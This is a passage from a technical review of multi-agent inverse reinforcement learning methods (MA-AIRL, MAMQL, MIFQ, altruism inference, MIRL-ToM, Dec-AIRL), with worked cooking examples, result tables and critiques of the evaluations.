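where a is a joint action. In the matching kitchen, if both cooks prefer tomato and β = 1, both bring tomatoes 61% of the time, both bring onions 22% of the time, and they fail to match 17% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, where neither cook sees the other's choice, they fail to match 32% of the time. MA-AIRL's model thus assumes closer coordination than cooks who choose independently could achieve.

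For given rewards, the settled frequencies are unique. This makes the mathematics easier, but it means the formula can't represent teams that settle on different conventions under the same rewards. If an observer used the formula above to explain the two stag hunters with a β of 4 who have settled on Hare, they would infer that the reward for hunting hare together is about 1.8 higher than for hunting stag together, when it is actually 2 lower.

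Calculating the settled frequencies is infeasible in a large game. MA-AIRL instead multiplies together the probabilities of each agent's recorded actions, given what its teammates did, to get a pseudolikelihood. Yu and colleagues prove that with enough recordings, maximising the pseudolikelihood gives the same answer as maximising the true likelihood, provided that the team follows the model.

The training procedure works as follows:

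1. Train a rough copy of each agent's policy directly from the recordings. This is called behaviour cloning.
2. Let the copies play together in the simulator.
3. For each agent, train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether an action came from the recordings or from the copy.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve each copy, with a reward for actions that its discriminator takes for recorded ones.
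5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the discriminators can no longer tell the difference.
6. Read each agent's reward from its discriminator.

The last step is possible because the discriminator has a special form:

Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(fᵢ) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)).

Here Dᵢ is the estimated probability that the action came from the recordings, qᵢ is the copy's probability of taking it, and fᵢ is a learned score. Suppose a recorded cook takes tomatoes 80% of the time and onions 20% of the time, while the copy takes each 50% of the time. If a sample contains equally many recorded and copied actions, the right estimate for tomatoes is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, so exp(f) must be 0.8. For onions, exp(f) must be 0.2. The difference in f is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which is the cook's advantage from tomatoes under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

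The copy's training reward, f − ln q, is 0.47 for tomatoes and −0.92 for onions, so the copy learns to take tomatoes more often. Once it takes them 80% of the time, the discriminator returns 0.5 for both ingredients, but f is still 1.39 higher for tomatoes. An earlier method, MA-GAIL, used a discriminator without this structure. Once its copies became perfect, the discriminator's output was 0.5 everywhere and contained no information about the reward.

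The score f is not yet the reward, because it also includes the future benefits of an action. MA-AIRL therefore splits it into a reward estimate and a potential-based shaping term:

fᵢ = gᵢ(s, a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s).

The function h is meant to account for the long-run value of each state, and g is the reward that the method returns. In theory, the discriminator takes every agent's action as input, but in the published pseudocode it takes only the agent's own action and the next state, so it gets information about teammates' actions only through their effect on that state.

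Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on simple simulated tasks. They trained expert agents on the true reward and gave each method 200 episodes of 50 steps from these experts as demonstrations. In cooperative navigation, where three agents have to reach three landmarks, MA-AIRL's agents averaged a return of −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the experts, −52.8 for MA-GAIL and −391.3 for random behaviour. The correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.88, compared with 0.56 for MA-GAIL. These were good results for 2019, but they did not report training new agents on the inferred reward in a changed environment. Being able to do this is the main reason to infer a reward instead of copying a policy.

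### MAMQL: learning a reward without a discriminator

In adversarial training, the copies and the discriminators keep changing in response to each other, which can make learning slow and unstable. MAMQL, which Haynam and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by training one function for each agent, called a critic. The critic estimates the long-run value of the agent's own action, averaged over what its teammates are likely to do:

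Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

The agent's policy follows directly from the critic through the Boltzmann formula, with Q̄ᵢ as the value of each action. The critic also implies a reward. An action's long-run value consists of its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting the latter leaves the reward:

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γE[Vᵢ(s′)].

Vᵢ is the value of a state to agent i, including a bonus for keeping its choices random. With β = 1, it equals ln Σ exp(Q̄ᵢ(s, a′)). Because the critic determines both the policy and the reward, MAMQL needs to minimise only one loss:

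(1 − γ) · E[Vᵢ(s₀)] − E[φ(R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ))].

The second average is taken over the recorded actions, so minimising the loss raises their implied rewards. The first term, the value of the starting state s₀, stops the critic from lowering the loss by raising every value. The function φ(x) = x − x²/4 limits the size of the rewards because it stops rising at x = 2.

For a single decision with β = 1 and the simpler choice φ(x) = x, the loss is smallest when the Boltzmann policy matches the recorded frequencies. For the cook who takes tomatoes 80% of the time, the advantage the critic learns for tomatoes is again 1.39. MAMQL therefore gives the same answer as MA-AIRL but doesn't use a discriminator.

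This figure is still an average over the teammate's choices. To get a reward for each joint action, MAMQL trains another network so that its average over those choices matches R̄ᵢ. Many different joint rewards have the same average. Suppose the other cook also brings tomatoes 80% of the time. In the true reward, tomatoes are better by 2 if the other cook brings tomatoes and worse by 1 if they bring onions, so the average advantage is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. A reward in which tomatoes are better by 1.4 whatever the other cook does has the same average advantage. A robot that learned this second reward would keep bringing tomatoes to a partner who always brings onions, and they would never make a soup.

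MAMQL's average over next states should include every combination of teammates' actions, but the method uses only the next state in the recording. Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces a bias, but expect it to matter less as the learned policies approach the recorded ones. Although the loss can be estimated from recordings alone, they generated new runs in a simulator for their experiments because they found that MAMQL performed better with them.

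### How well MAMQL did

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated environments. In Gems, a red and a blue agent walk around a grid for 45 moves. Each gets 1 point for a gem of its own colour, and both get 6 points if they stand on purple gems at the same time. The other two are Overcooked and the traffic intersection, where each of four cars can slow down, keep its speed or speed up.

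All the demonstrations came from agents trained by reinforcement learning, and none came from people. Haynam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that human biases may not fit the Boltzmann formula. The comparison includes IQ-Learn, the single-agent method on which MAMQL builds, in one version that treats each agent separately and another whose critic takes everyone's actions as input. The returns are averages over 1,000 test episodes:

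| Method | Gems (per agent) | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, separate agents | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL came close to the experts in Gems and matched them at the intersection, but earned only 54% of their return in Overcooked. It's hard to judge how well the cars drove at the intersection. The paper defines the return as the sum over all agents, which would make four safe arrivals worth 8. The reported return is lower, so either MAMQL and the experts both crashed often, or the figure is an average per car.

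MA-AIRL's poor results are surprising because it came close to the experts' performance in Yu and colleagues' own tests. Those tests used different environments and started from cloned policies, which may explain part of the gap. I trust the comparison with IQ-Learn more because MAMQL directly extends IQ-Learn.

MAMQL needed 13,000 episodes of practice to learn a good policy in Gems, 4,000 in Overcooked and 10,000 at the intersection. The joint-action version of IQ-Learn needed 45,000, 31,000 and 43,000. The amount of recorded data is less clear, because Haynam and colleagues give the dataset sizes as 20,000 episodes for Gems, 2,000 for Overcooked and 70,000 for the intersection, but elsewhere describe datasets of 500 to 70,000 steps. If the Overcooked figure counts steps, it would be about 40 episodes, since an episode there lasts up to 50 steps. With smaller datasets, MAMQL kept its lead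 and its returns fell more slowly than those of the other methods.

Haynam and colleagues report that the squared error of MAMQL's inferred rewards is 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. This is strong evidence that MAMQL improves on them, but a ratio doesn't show whether the reward is accurate enough to use. The returns in the table don't show this either, since they come from policies that MAMQL learned together with the reward, not from new agents trained on it afterwards.

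### Factorised learning for fully cooperative teams

Learning a value for every joint action becomes impractical as teams grow. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions per state. Learning a separate value function for each agent requires only 50 values per state, but ignores how the agents depend on one another. In *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024) seek a compromise between these approaches for teams that share one reward and whose members each see only part of the situation.

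MIFQ gives each agent a local critic that depends only on that agent's observations and actions. As in MAMQL, this critic implies a policy, a state value and a reward. Two mixing networks combine the local values and rewards into totals for the team, and a single loss trains the critics and mixing networks together. The mixing weights depend on the full state of the game, which is available during training. After training, each agent can act using only its local critic.

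The mixing weights are never negative, so raising one agent's local reward can't worsen the team's objective. With a suitable network, this also makes the loss convex in the local values, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum among those values. Value decomposition therefore makes large teams manageable, lets them train with shared information and avoids adversarial training.

A mixing network with non-negative weights cannot represent some forms of teamwork. If the matching kitchen is treated as a single decision, the first cook's local score must be higher for tomatoes when the partner brings tomatoes and higher for onions when the partner brings onions. But each ingredient has only one local score, whatever the partner brings, so the network cannot represent this reward. The constraint is less restrictive in tasks with several steps, because the agents can observe and respond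 to each other.

Bui and colleagues tested MIFQ in the strategy game StarCraft II, in teams of five or ten units, using up to 4,096 recorded games from trained agents. Across six types of battle, these experts won 74 to 90% of the time and MIFQ won 49 to 63%. Separate learners won 15 to 25%, and a version that added up the local values won 16 to 38%, so the learned mixing made a large difference. On three simpler cooperative tasks, MIFQ was barely better than behaviour cloning on two and worse on the third. The main results cover only win rates and returns, so they are evidence that MIFQ imitates well but don't show whether it recovers what a team values.

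### When there is no simulator

In their original experiments, MA-AIRL, MAMQL and MIFQ were all trained in a simulator, which researchers who record real people or animals rarely have. Zhang and colleagues designed MA-UITD, published in October 2026, to work from a fixed set of recordings and to allow continuous actions, such as a change of speed or direction.

The method describes each state by a list of features, which it learns from the data, and gives each agent a weight for every feature. It then estimates how much of each feature will follow from an action, averaged over the teammates' behaviour and discounted over time. These estimates are called successor features. Suppose picking up an onion leads to 0.8 discounted soups and 3 discounted steps spent close to the other cook. If a cook's weights are 10 for soup and −1 for closeness, the action is worth 0.8 × 10 − 3 × 1 = 5 to that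 cook. A cook with weights of 10 and 0 would value the same outcome at 8.

Training combines two objectives, neither of which requires a model of the environment. The first adjusts the weights and features so that each recorded action scores higher than randomly drawn alternatives. The second keeps the successor features at each step consistent with the features of the next state and the successor features that follow.

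In simulations with discrete actions, MA-UITD outperformed the earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to recordings of animals foraging together and inferred different rewards for leaders and followers, both for where they liked to be and how they interacted. Nobody knows the animals' true rewards, so this shows that the method can produce an interpretable account, but not that the account is correct. A remaining problem is that training gives actions low scores merely because they don't appear in the recordings.

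### How failures show

A method can copy a team well and still learn a poor reward. In cooperative navigation, the reward learned by MA-GAIL at first correlated well with the true one, but the correlation fell sharply as training continued, even though the final policies were fairly close to the experts'. To detect this failure, a researcher can train new agents from scratch on the inferred reward and test them in a different layout with different partners.

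Sometimes the inferred reward comes mostly from the researcher's prior assumptions. In another soccer simulation, Lin and colleagues in 2018 pitted a player with inferred rewards against one with the true rewards. When the prior assumed only that having the ball is good, the player with the inferred rewards never won, and its opponent won 32% of the games. When the prior also included the position of the goals and which rewards had to be equal, each player won about 25% and the rest were draws. The observer knew the players' behaviour exactly, and it was the same in both cases, so the behaviour alone did not determine the rewards.

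According to the same paper, the distance between an inferred reward and the true reward can also be a misleading measure of quality. In a game of fixed length, adding a large constant to every reward creates a large error but does not change which choices are best. A small error, however, can reverse the choice between two options of nearly equal value.

Average returns can hide the fact that agents ignore one kind of reward. In Gems, the joint-action version of IQ-Learn earned 88% as much as MAMQL, but its agents went only for the purple gems, while MAMQL's agents also picked up gems of their own colour on the way. Reporting shared and individual rewards separately would show this.

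Copying errors build up over long tasks. Making a soup in Overcooked takes about 50 steps in the right order, and behaviour cloning almost never finished one. A small mistake puts the cook in a situation the recordings don't cover, where another mistake is more likely. An agent with this problem typically predicts recorded actions well but fails when it has to act for a whole episode.

Failures are hardest to spot when an inferred reward fits the behaviour but not the motive. A cook who washes the dishes every evening may enjoy it or may be doing a fellow cook a favour. In the tests in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, both MAMQL and MA-AIRL misjudged how much agents cared about their teammates.

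## Separating an agent's own goals from its concern for teammates

A cook who passes a teammate an onion may like passing onions, or may want the teammate to finish a soup. Someone building a robot to help that cook needs to know which, even though an observer could predict the next pass without knowing. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) try to separate the two motives by watching the same agents work in different groups.

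### The altruism scale

In their model, each agent i has its own reward rᵢ, which depends on the state and on its own action, and an altruism level λᵢ. In a group of n agents, it acts on the combined reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ · (Σ rₖ) / (n − 1),

where the sum runs over its teammates, so λᵢ multiplies their average reward. The scale goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Sawyer. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 1 cares about its teammates' average reward as much as its own. At λ = −1, hurting them matters as much to the agent as its own welfare.

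If every agent has λ = −1, the combined rewards add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. If every agent has λ = n − 1, which is 1 for two agents, they all share one reward function. In a team of four, however, an agent with λ = 1 weighs its own reward three times as heavily as any one teammate's.

In the example of the couple and the dishes, the person who dislikes washing gets −1 + 6λ from washing and 2 + 2λ from cooking, so they will still wash if the weight λ is above 0.75.

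In the onion case, altruism works only through what happens later, because the teammate's reward at any moment depends on the teammate's own action. Suppose passing the onion lets the teammate earn 2 points later on (after discounting) and has no other effect. If p is the cook's own reward for passing, the total advantage of passing is p + 2λ. An observer who sees the cook pass 73% of the time, and knows that β = 1, can conclude that p + 2λ = 1. Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, and they make different predictions only when the teammate changes:

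| Explanation | Chance of passing if the teammate gains 2 | Chance of passing if the teammate gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes passing, is selfish (p = 1, λ = 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Doesn't care about passing, is altruistic (p = 0, λ = 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Loves passing, is spiteful (p = 2, λ = −0.5) | 0.73 | 0.88 |

This calculation assumes that the observer knows how much each teammate gains. An observer who doesn't know this can't determine λ from the passes alone, because halving λ and doubling the teammate's reward would predict the same passes. The observer therefore also has to infer the teammates' rewards from the teammates' own behaviour.

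### What several groups reveal

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each group plays a quantal response equilibrium and that the observer knows β. With only one group, even an observer who knows every agent's altruism level can determine the agents' own rewards only up to potential-based shaping. Their main theorem is that if there are n + 1 agents and the observer sees each of them in two sufficiently different groups, the agents' behaviour determines every altruism level exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant.

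This takes as few as three groups. With four agents in teams of three, for example, the observer could watch agents 1, 2 and 3, then 2, 3 and 4, then 1, 3 and 4.

"Sufficiently different" refers to the rank of a matrix, which measures how many independent constraints the two groups provide. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that a cook likes holding onions. In one group, shaping can offset this mistake with a later penalty. The penalty's size and timing depend on what usually happens after each of the cook's actions, which depends on the teammates. To fit both groups, the same mistaken reward and penalty must cancel out with both sets of teammates. Under the rank condition, only a constant added everywhere can do this.

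The condition fails if the new teammates behave the same way as the old ones, or if their behaviour doesn't affect what happens after the cook acts. It is also hard to check. For a kitchen with 3,420 states and five actions, the matrix has 17,100 rows and 6,840 columns, and its rank must be 6,839. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge this difficulty, especially when β is unknown, and recommend using whatever groups are available.

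I think the theorem also needs two unstated conditions. First, the teammates must want something for themselves. Suppose a cook works with one person who only wants to help and another who only wants to get in the way. The two can behave differently enough to satisfy the rank condition, but neither has goals of their own for the cook to care about, so any value of λ fits.

Second, the agents can't all have an altruism level of exactly −1. Suppose they do, and each cook gets an extra point whenever the radio is on. Each cook's extra point is then canceled by the average of the teammates' extra points, so nobody in any group behaves differently and the observer can't tell whether the cooks like the radio. Both conditions rule out only special cases, but I expect poor estimates for teams close to either one.

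Like Freihaut and Ramponi, Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each reward function has a unique quantal response equilibrium, which may not hold for cooperative teams. In simulations in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), games with more players needed more exploration to have a single equilibrium. The theorem still holds when there are several equilibria, since it can start from whichever one a group displays, but having several affects one of the two inference methods.

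### Two ways to infer the rewards

Both methods are Bayesian, so they produce a range of plausible rewards and altruism levels instead of one best guess. The direct reward posterior (DRP) fits equilibrium policies to the recordings:

1. Propose a reward and an altruism level for every agent.
2. Compute the quantal response equilibrium of each group under that proposal.
3. Calculate how likely the recorded actions are in those equilibria, averaging over plausible values of β.
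4. Combine this with the prior probability of the proposal.

Step 2 is slow because it requires solving a game for every group and every proposal. It can also go wrong if a game has several equilibria and the computer finds one other than the one in the recordings.

The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) avoids solving for equilibria. It first estimates each group's policies from the recordings alone, then uses a gap function to measure how far those policies would be from an equilibrium under each proposed reward. The reward's prior probability is multiplied by exp(−c · gap), where c sets how close to optimal the observer expects the agents' behavior to be.

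Villin and Dimitrakakis try two gap functions. The QRE imitation gap (QIG) is the most that any agent could gain by switching to its best response. The policy stability gap (PSG), which is much easier to compute, compares each agent's policy with the Boltzmann response to its teammates.

Suppose the cook in the table also passes 73% of the time to the teammate who gains nothing. The selfish explanation predicts this exactly, so its PSG is 0. The altruistic explanation predicts 50%, which gives a PSG of

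0.73 · ln(0.73/0.50) + 0.27 · ln(0.27/0.50) ≈ 0.11.

If c is 20, the selfish explanation becomes about nine times as plausible as the altruistic one.

The PSG version of PORP still seems to rely on a rationality assumption, because it measures every agent against a Boltzmann response. Villin and Dimitrakakis present PORP as making no such assumption, but this version only allows departures from Boltzmann behaviour without explaining them. They also acknowledge that it's unclear whether either gap captures human irrationality.

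### Results in random games

The main benchmark uses randomly generated games with 512 states and five actions. Four simulated agents play in teams of three, with altruism levels anywhere from −5 to 5. Each method gets 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either from one group or split across all four. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted MAMQL and MA-AIRL to the altruism model and gave them the true β, but did not extend them to learn from several groups. An error of 1 is what random guessing would produce:

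| Method | Groups | Error in altruism | Error in own rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG | 4 | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| DRP | 4 | 0.040 | 0.091 |
| PORP with QIG | 4 | 0.392 | 0.338 |
| DRP | 1 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| PORP with PSG | 1 | 0.352 | 0.474 |
| PORP with QIG | 1 | 1.431 | 1.003 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 1.526 |
| MA-AIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 1.555 |

(The paper labels the last column "×10³", which doesn't fit the stated scale, so I would rely only on comparisons within it.)

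Using data from four groups instead of one cut PORP-PSG's altruism error by a factor of about 15, without increasing the total amount of data. The errors are squared, so if random guessing means picking a number between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6 on that scale, and MAMQL's 0.855 to about 3.8.

DRP did surprisingly well with one group, although in theory one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. Its assumptions matched how the simulated agents behaved, and the prior probably resolved much of the ambiguity in the recordings. In a separate test, Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards nearly uniform, and the estimates of the agents' own rewards became no better than random guessing. The theorem guarantees an answer without any prior, but only for an observer who knows the policies exactly.

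PORP-PSG took about six minutes per game, compared with 103 minutes for DRP and five for MAMQL. It was stable for β between about 2 and 20. (The paper gives 0.05 to 0.5, but β appears to mean the amount of randomness there, so I have inverted the figures.) Behaviour that was almost random or almost deterministic was harder to interpret.

In smaller games with teams of four drawn from six agents, five groups were enough to improve the estimates substantially. The drawback of adding more groups was that each had fewer recordings, since the total was fixed. DRP became less accurate as the data grew, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of fitting equilibria to larger datasets.

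### Three chefs and an artificial partner

The second experiment tests whether the inferred rewards are good enough to help someone. Three simulated chefs work in pairs in a kitchen based on Overcooked. Chef 1 gets a point for delivering soup, chef 3 for cooking it, and chef 2 for both. All three are slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, and may block the pot, for example. Each method gets 1,000 recordings, either all from chefs 1 and 2 or split across the three pairs.

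Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced chef 1 or chef 2 with an artificial agent. It acted on the inferred reward of the chef it replaced, plus the partner's inferred reward multiplied by an altruism level that the researchers chose, from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued their own true reward selfishly. The comparison was with an "oracle" agent that used the true rewards:

| Method | Pairs | Error in altruism | Error in own rewards | Difference from the oracle's policy | Error in the partner's value |
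|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG | 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP with PSG | 1 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With three pairs, PORP-PSG produced agents that closely matched the oracle at every altruism level, although it had learned only from antisocial chefs. With MAMQL's rewards, raising the agent's altruism level did not help the partner and sometimes left them worse off.

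This can happen when an observer mistakes a teammate's motives. Suppose chef 2 blocks the pot out of spite, and the observer infers that chef 2 likes standing there. An agent that tries to satisfy this nonexistent preference will keep the pot free for chef 2 to block, and a more altruistic agent will try harder to do so. Zhang and colleagues report a related problem in a task where two agents have to cover two landmarks. The agents had the same goal, but MAMQL inferred markedly different rewards for them.

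Behaviour cloning came closer to the oracle's policy than MAMQL did, but had the largest error in the partner's value. Imitation accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent treats its partner.

The altruism estimates are less accurate than they look. If we interpret random guessing as before, PORP-PSG's error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, which is as wide as the whole range of the chefs' true altruism levels. The method could not reliably tell a neutral chef from a mildly spiteful one. This did little harm here because the researchers replaced the inferred altruism level with one they chose, and needed only the estimates of the chefs' own rewards to be accurate.

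### How far the results carry

The comparison with MAMQL combines two advantages of PORP-PSG, a different algorithm and recordings of more groups. With one pair of chefs, the two methods had almost identical altruism errors, and their partner-value errors were 0.330 for PORP-PSG and 0.450 for MAMQL. Most of the improvement in the kitchen experiment came from using recordings of three pairs. A version of MAMQL that could learn from several groups might close much of the gap, but the paper doesn't test one. The kitchen experiment also omits MA-AIRL and DRP, the latter because it was too slow.

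The method needs a model of how the environment works, and the kitchen was the largest that fitted into the graphics card's memory. The method also used a thousand recordings of 1,000 steps each, which would be nearly 280 hours of cooking at one move per second.

All the recordings came from simulated agents in a quantal response equilibrium who all had the same β. Data from real groups are rarely this clean. In the foraging recordings that Zhang and colleagues analysed, follower mice seemed to value being close to their partner more than leaders did. A follower may like company, or may have learned that staying close leads to food. Pairing each mouse with new partners could help distinguish these two explanations.

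A more basic problem is that a single number may not capture people's concern for others. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had 73 people choose between ways of dividing points with another person, and compared 526 formulas for their preferences. The best formula had seven parameters, including separate ones for envy (dislike of being behind) and guilt (dislike of being ahead). It fitted far better than the best formula with only an altruism weight and an exponent, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Most participants gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, but weighted their own about nine times as heavily.

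Envy and guilt would make an agent's altruism level depend on whether it is ahead or behind. Suppose someone values their own points but subtracts 0.3 for each point they are ahead of a teammate and 0.2 for each point they are behind. When ahead, they act like a person with λ = 0.43, and when behind, like one with λ = −0.17. If they are usually ahead in one group and behind in another, comparing the groups will mislead an observer who assumes a fixed λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone.

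Finally, the agents in the model know one another's rewards. This assumption may be reasonable for people who have worked together for years, but a new cook may pass an onion to someone who wanted a tomato. An observer who assumes the cook knew what the other person wanted could mistake a failed attempt to help for indifference or spite.

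## Inferring rewards when teammates do not know each other's goals

Equilibrium-based methods assume that every agent responds to what its teammates actually do. Agents that are still learning their teammates' goals will sometimes guess wrong and respond to that guess instead.

In the kitchen where the two ingredients must match, such a mistake can mislead an observer. Suppose a new cook expects the other cook to bring onions nine times in ten, but the other cook brings tomatoes nine times in ten. The new cook brings onions three times before noticing. An observer who assumes an equilibrium believes that the new cook knew about the tomatoes and brought onions anyway. Starting from even odds, with β = 1, this observer becomes 91% confident that the new cook prefers onion soup. An observer who knows what the new cook expected becomes only 67% confident.

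Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) add in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* that teammates keep adapting to one another, so even a correct belief can soon be out of date. They think a recording of such a team is unlikely to come from one fixed equilibrium that everyone knew in advance.

In decentralised inference, the observer considers each agent separately, works out what that agent could have known or believed at each moment, and looks for a reward that explains its choices given those beliefs. A single equilibrium does not have to explain every agent's behaviour.

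### MIRL-ToM: reconstructing what each agent believed

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. Wu and colleagues' method, MIRL-ToM, assumes that teammates reason about one another in this way. The researcher starts with a list of baseline profiles, which are reward functions for typical kinds of teammate, and then proceeds in two phases.

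The first phase reconstructs each agent's beliefs about its teammates:

1. Choose a starting belief, for example that every profile is equally likely.
2. At each step of the recording, update the probability b(m) of each profile m by Bayes' rule: b′(m) ∝ P(a | m) · b(m), where a is the action the teammate took.
3. Store the resulting belief next to that step.

For example, a teammate who cares mostly about rescue work might treat an injured person 60% of the time, while one who cares mostly about staying close to others might do so only 20% of the time. An agent that starts with even odds gives the rescue profile a probability of 0.75 after seeing one treatment and 0.9 after seeing two.

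The second phase infers the rewards, one agent at a time:

1. Guess a set of weights for the agent's reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as "searches a new location".
2. Simulate the agent planning with those weights, while its teammates act according to the stored beliefs.
3. Compare how often each feature occurs in the simulation and in the recording. If the recorded agent searched more, raise the weight on searching.
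4. Repeat until the two match.

This second phase is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, a single-agent method that applies the Boltzmann formula to whole runs, making a run's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. No agent's inference depends on the rewards inferred for the others, so all the inferences can run in parallel.

Wu and colleagues tested MIRL-ToM on a simulated rescue mission. A Medic and an Explorer search a grid for victims, and both have to be in the same place to evacuate a victim. Only the Medic can treat victims, wait or call for help. The data were 16 recordings of 25 steps each, from simulated agents who knew each other's rewards, but the information that they knew them was not given to MIRL-ToM.

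The table gives the Explorer's inferred weights under three assumptions about what it believed of the Medic:

| What the Explorer values | True weight | Knew the Medic's goals | Chose among true, opposite and random goals | Chose among random, task-focused and social goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to a teammate who calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
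| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

All three sets of weights reproduced the Explorer's behaviour well, with total differences in feature counts of 1.3 to 3.1, compared with 2.3 for a fresh run with the true weights and 14.8 for an agent with the opposite goals. But the share of weight on answering a call ranged from almost zero to more than half across the three sets. The weights inferred with theory of mind were very close to those inferred with known goals for the Medic but not for the Explorer, although Wu and colleagues describe them as very close without making this distinction.

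The weights inferred for the Medic were stable but wrong. The weight on waiting was between 0.23 and 0.27, when the true value was 0.03, and the weight on evacuation was less than half its true value. The Medic spent about 9 of the 25 steps waiting, often because evacuation required the Explorer, so it is hard to tell from the recordings whether the Medic likes waiting or only tolerates it.

The results depend heavily on the choice of profiles. When Wu and colleagues made each agent believe throughout that its teammate's goals were the opposite of what they really were, the inferred weights never settled. The results in the last column of the table are more encouraging because the list used there did not include the Medic's true reward.

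In a final test, each simulated agent started out unsure whether its teammate had the true goals, the opposite goals or none, and learned during the mission. MIRL-ToM again reproduced their behaviour, with differences in feature counts of about 2.6 for both agents. The paper doesn't compare MIRL-ToM with an equilibrium-based method on these recordings, so it doesn't show how much modelling beliefs helps.

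Wu and colleagues named human data as the next step and suggested adding each round's inferred rewards to the list of profiles. Other researchers have since tried to do without a fixed list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents a method for a robot to cook with a person when it does not know their possible goals beforehand and there may be infinitely many. The robot uses what the person says and does, and asks questions when needed. MIRL-ToM, by contrast, assumes that teammates coordinate without explicit communication.

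Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues (2025), who include one of MIRL-ToM's inventors, argue for more realistic settings in *AI as Collaborative Partner*. They complain that much research on human-AI teams still divides tasks superficially and relies on rigid, turn-based communication.

### Dec-AIRL: acting on what each party can see

Teammates with a common goal can still lack information about each other. When the robot and the person clashed at the conveyor belt by both putting down an onion, the robot was following a policy learned with MA-AIRL. That policy depends on whether the person has judged their onion to be blemished, which the robot had to guess from across the belt.

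*Dec-AIRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) replaces the Markov game with a decentralised Markov decision process. The full state s consists of a local state for each agent, s₁ and s₂. The agents share a reward R(s, a), but each chooses its action based only on its own local state, with a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

In the onion task, a local state records where the agent's onion is, where its hand is, whether it has judged the onion good or bad, and whether the other agent is reaching for the belt at the same time. This gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 local states. The robot can therefore react to the person reaching for the belt at the same time, but not to how the person has judged an onion.

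The learning algorithm sees more than either agent, because it receives the joint recordings, which come from a camera facing each person. It follows the same training loop as MA-AIRL, with these differences:

- The policies start out random instead of cloned from the recordings.
- One discriminator judges the joint behaviour, and both agents receive the same reward, log D − log(1 − D), where D is the estimated probability that the behaviour is recorded.
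- A central critic judges the full state during training, but each policy uses only its own local state.

After training, the robot gets the policy of the person it will replace.

The published algorithm returns log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. This is a poor measure of what the team values because, as with MA-GAIL, it contains no information once the policies copy the recordings perfectly. Neither of the paper's experiments tests the inferred reward separately from the policies.

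The first experiment was a simulation in which a robot arm feeds a patient who leans towards the spoon. Trained agents supplied the demonstrations. During testing, Sengadu Suresh and colleagues slightly distorted the robot's information about the patient, as a real camera might. Co-GAIL, one of the two baselines, is an imitation method that assumes access to the full state:

| Method | Steps to feed the patient | Unwanted contacts | Reward |
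|---|---|---|---|
| Trained experts | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

For the onion task, four pairs of people supplied 40 recordings, with about 25,000 joint states and actions in total. Across 2,304 states, the best Dec-AIRL policy led to 27 clashes, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL.

The test with a physical robot was much smaller. Lab members following a fixed routine sorted five batches of ten onions with the robot under each policy. The human-robot team removed 75% of the blemished onions with Dec-AIRL and 60% with MA-AIRL, while two people removed 100%. The difference between Dec-AIRL and MA-AIRL was about one onion per batch. All three teams also put some good onions in the bin.

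These results support limiting a robot's policy to what the robot can observe. They provide less evidence about inferring unknown goals, because Dec-AIRL assumes that all teammates share the same goal.

### Teammates who come and go, or get tired

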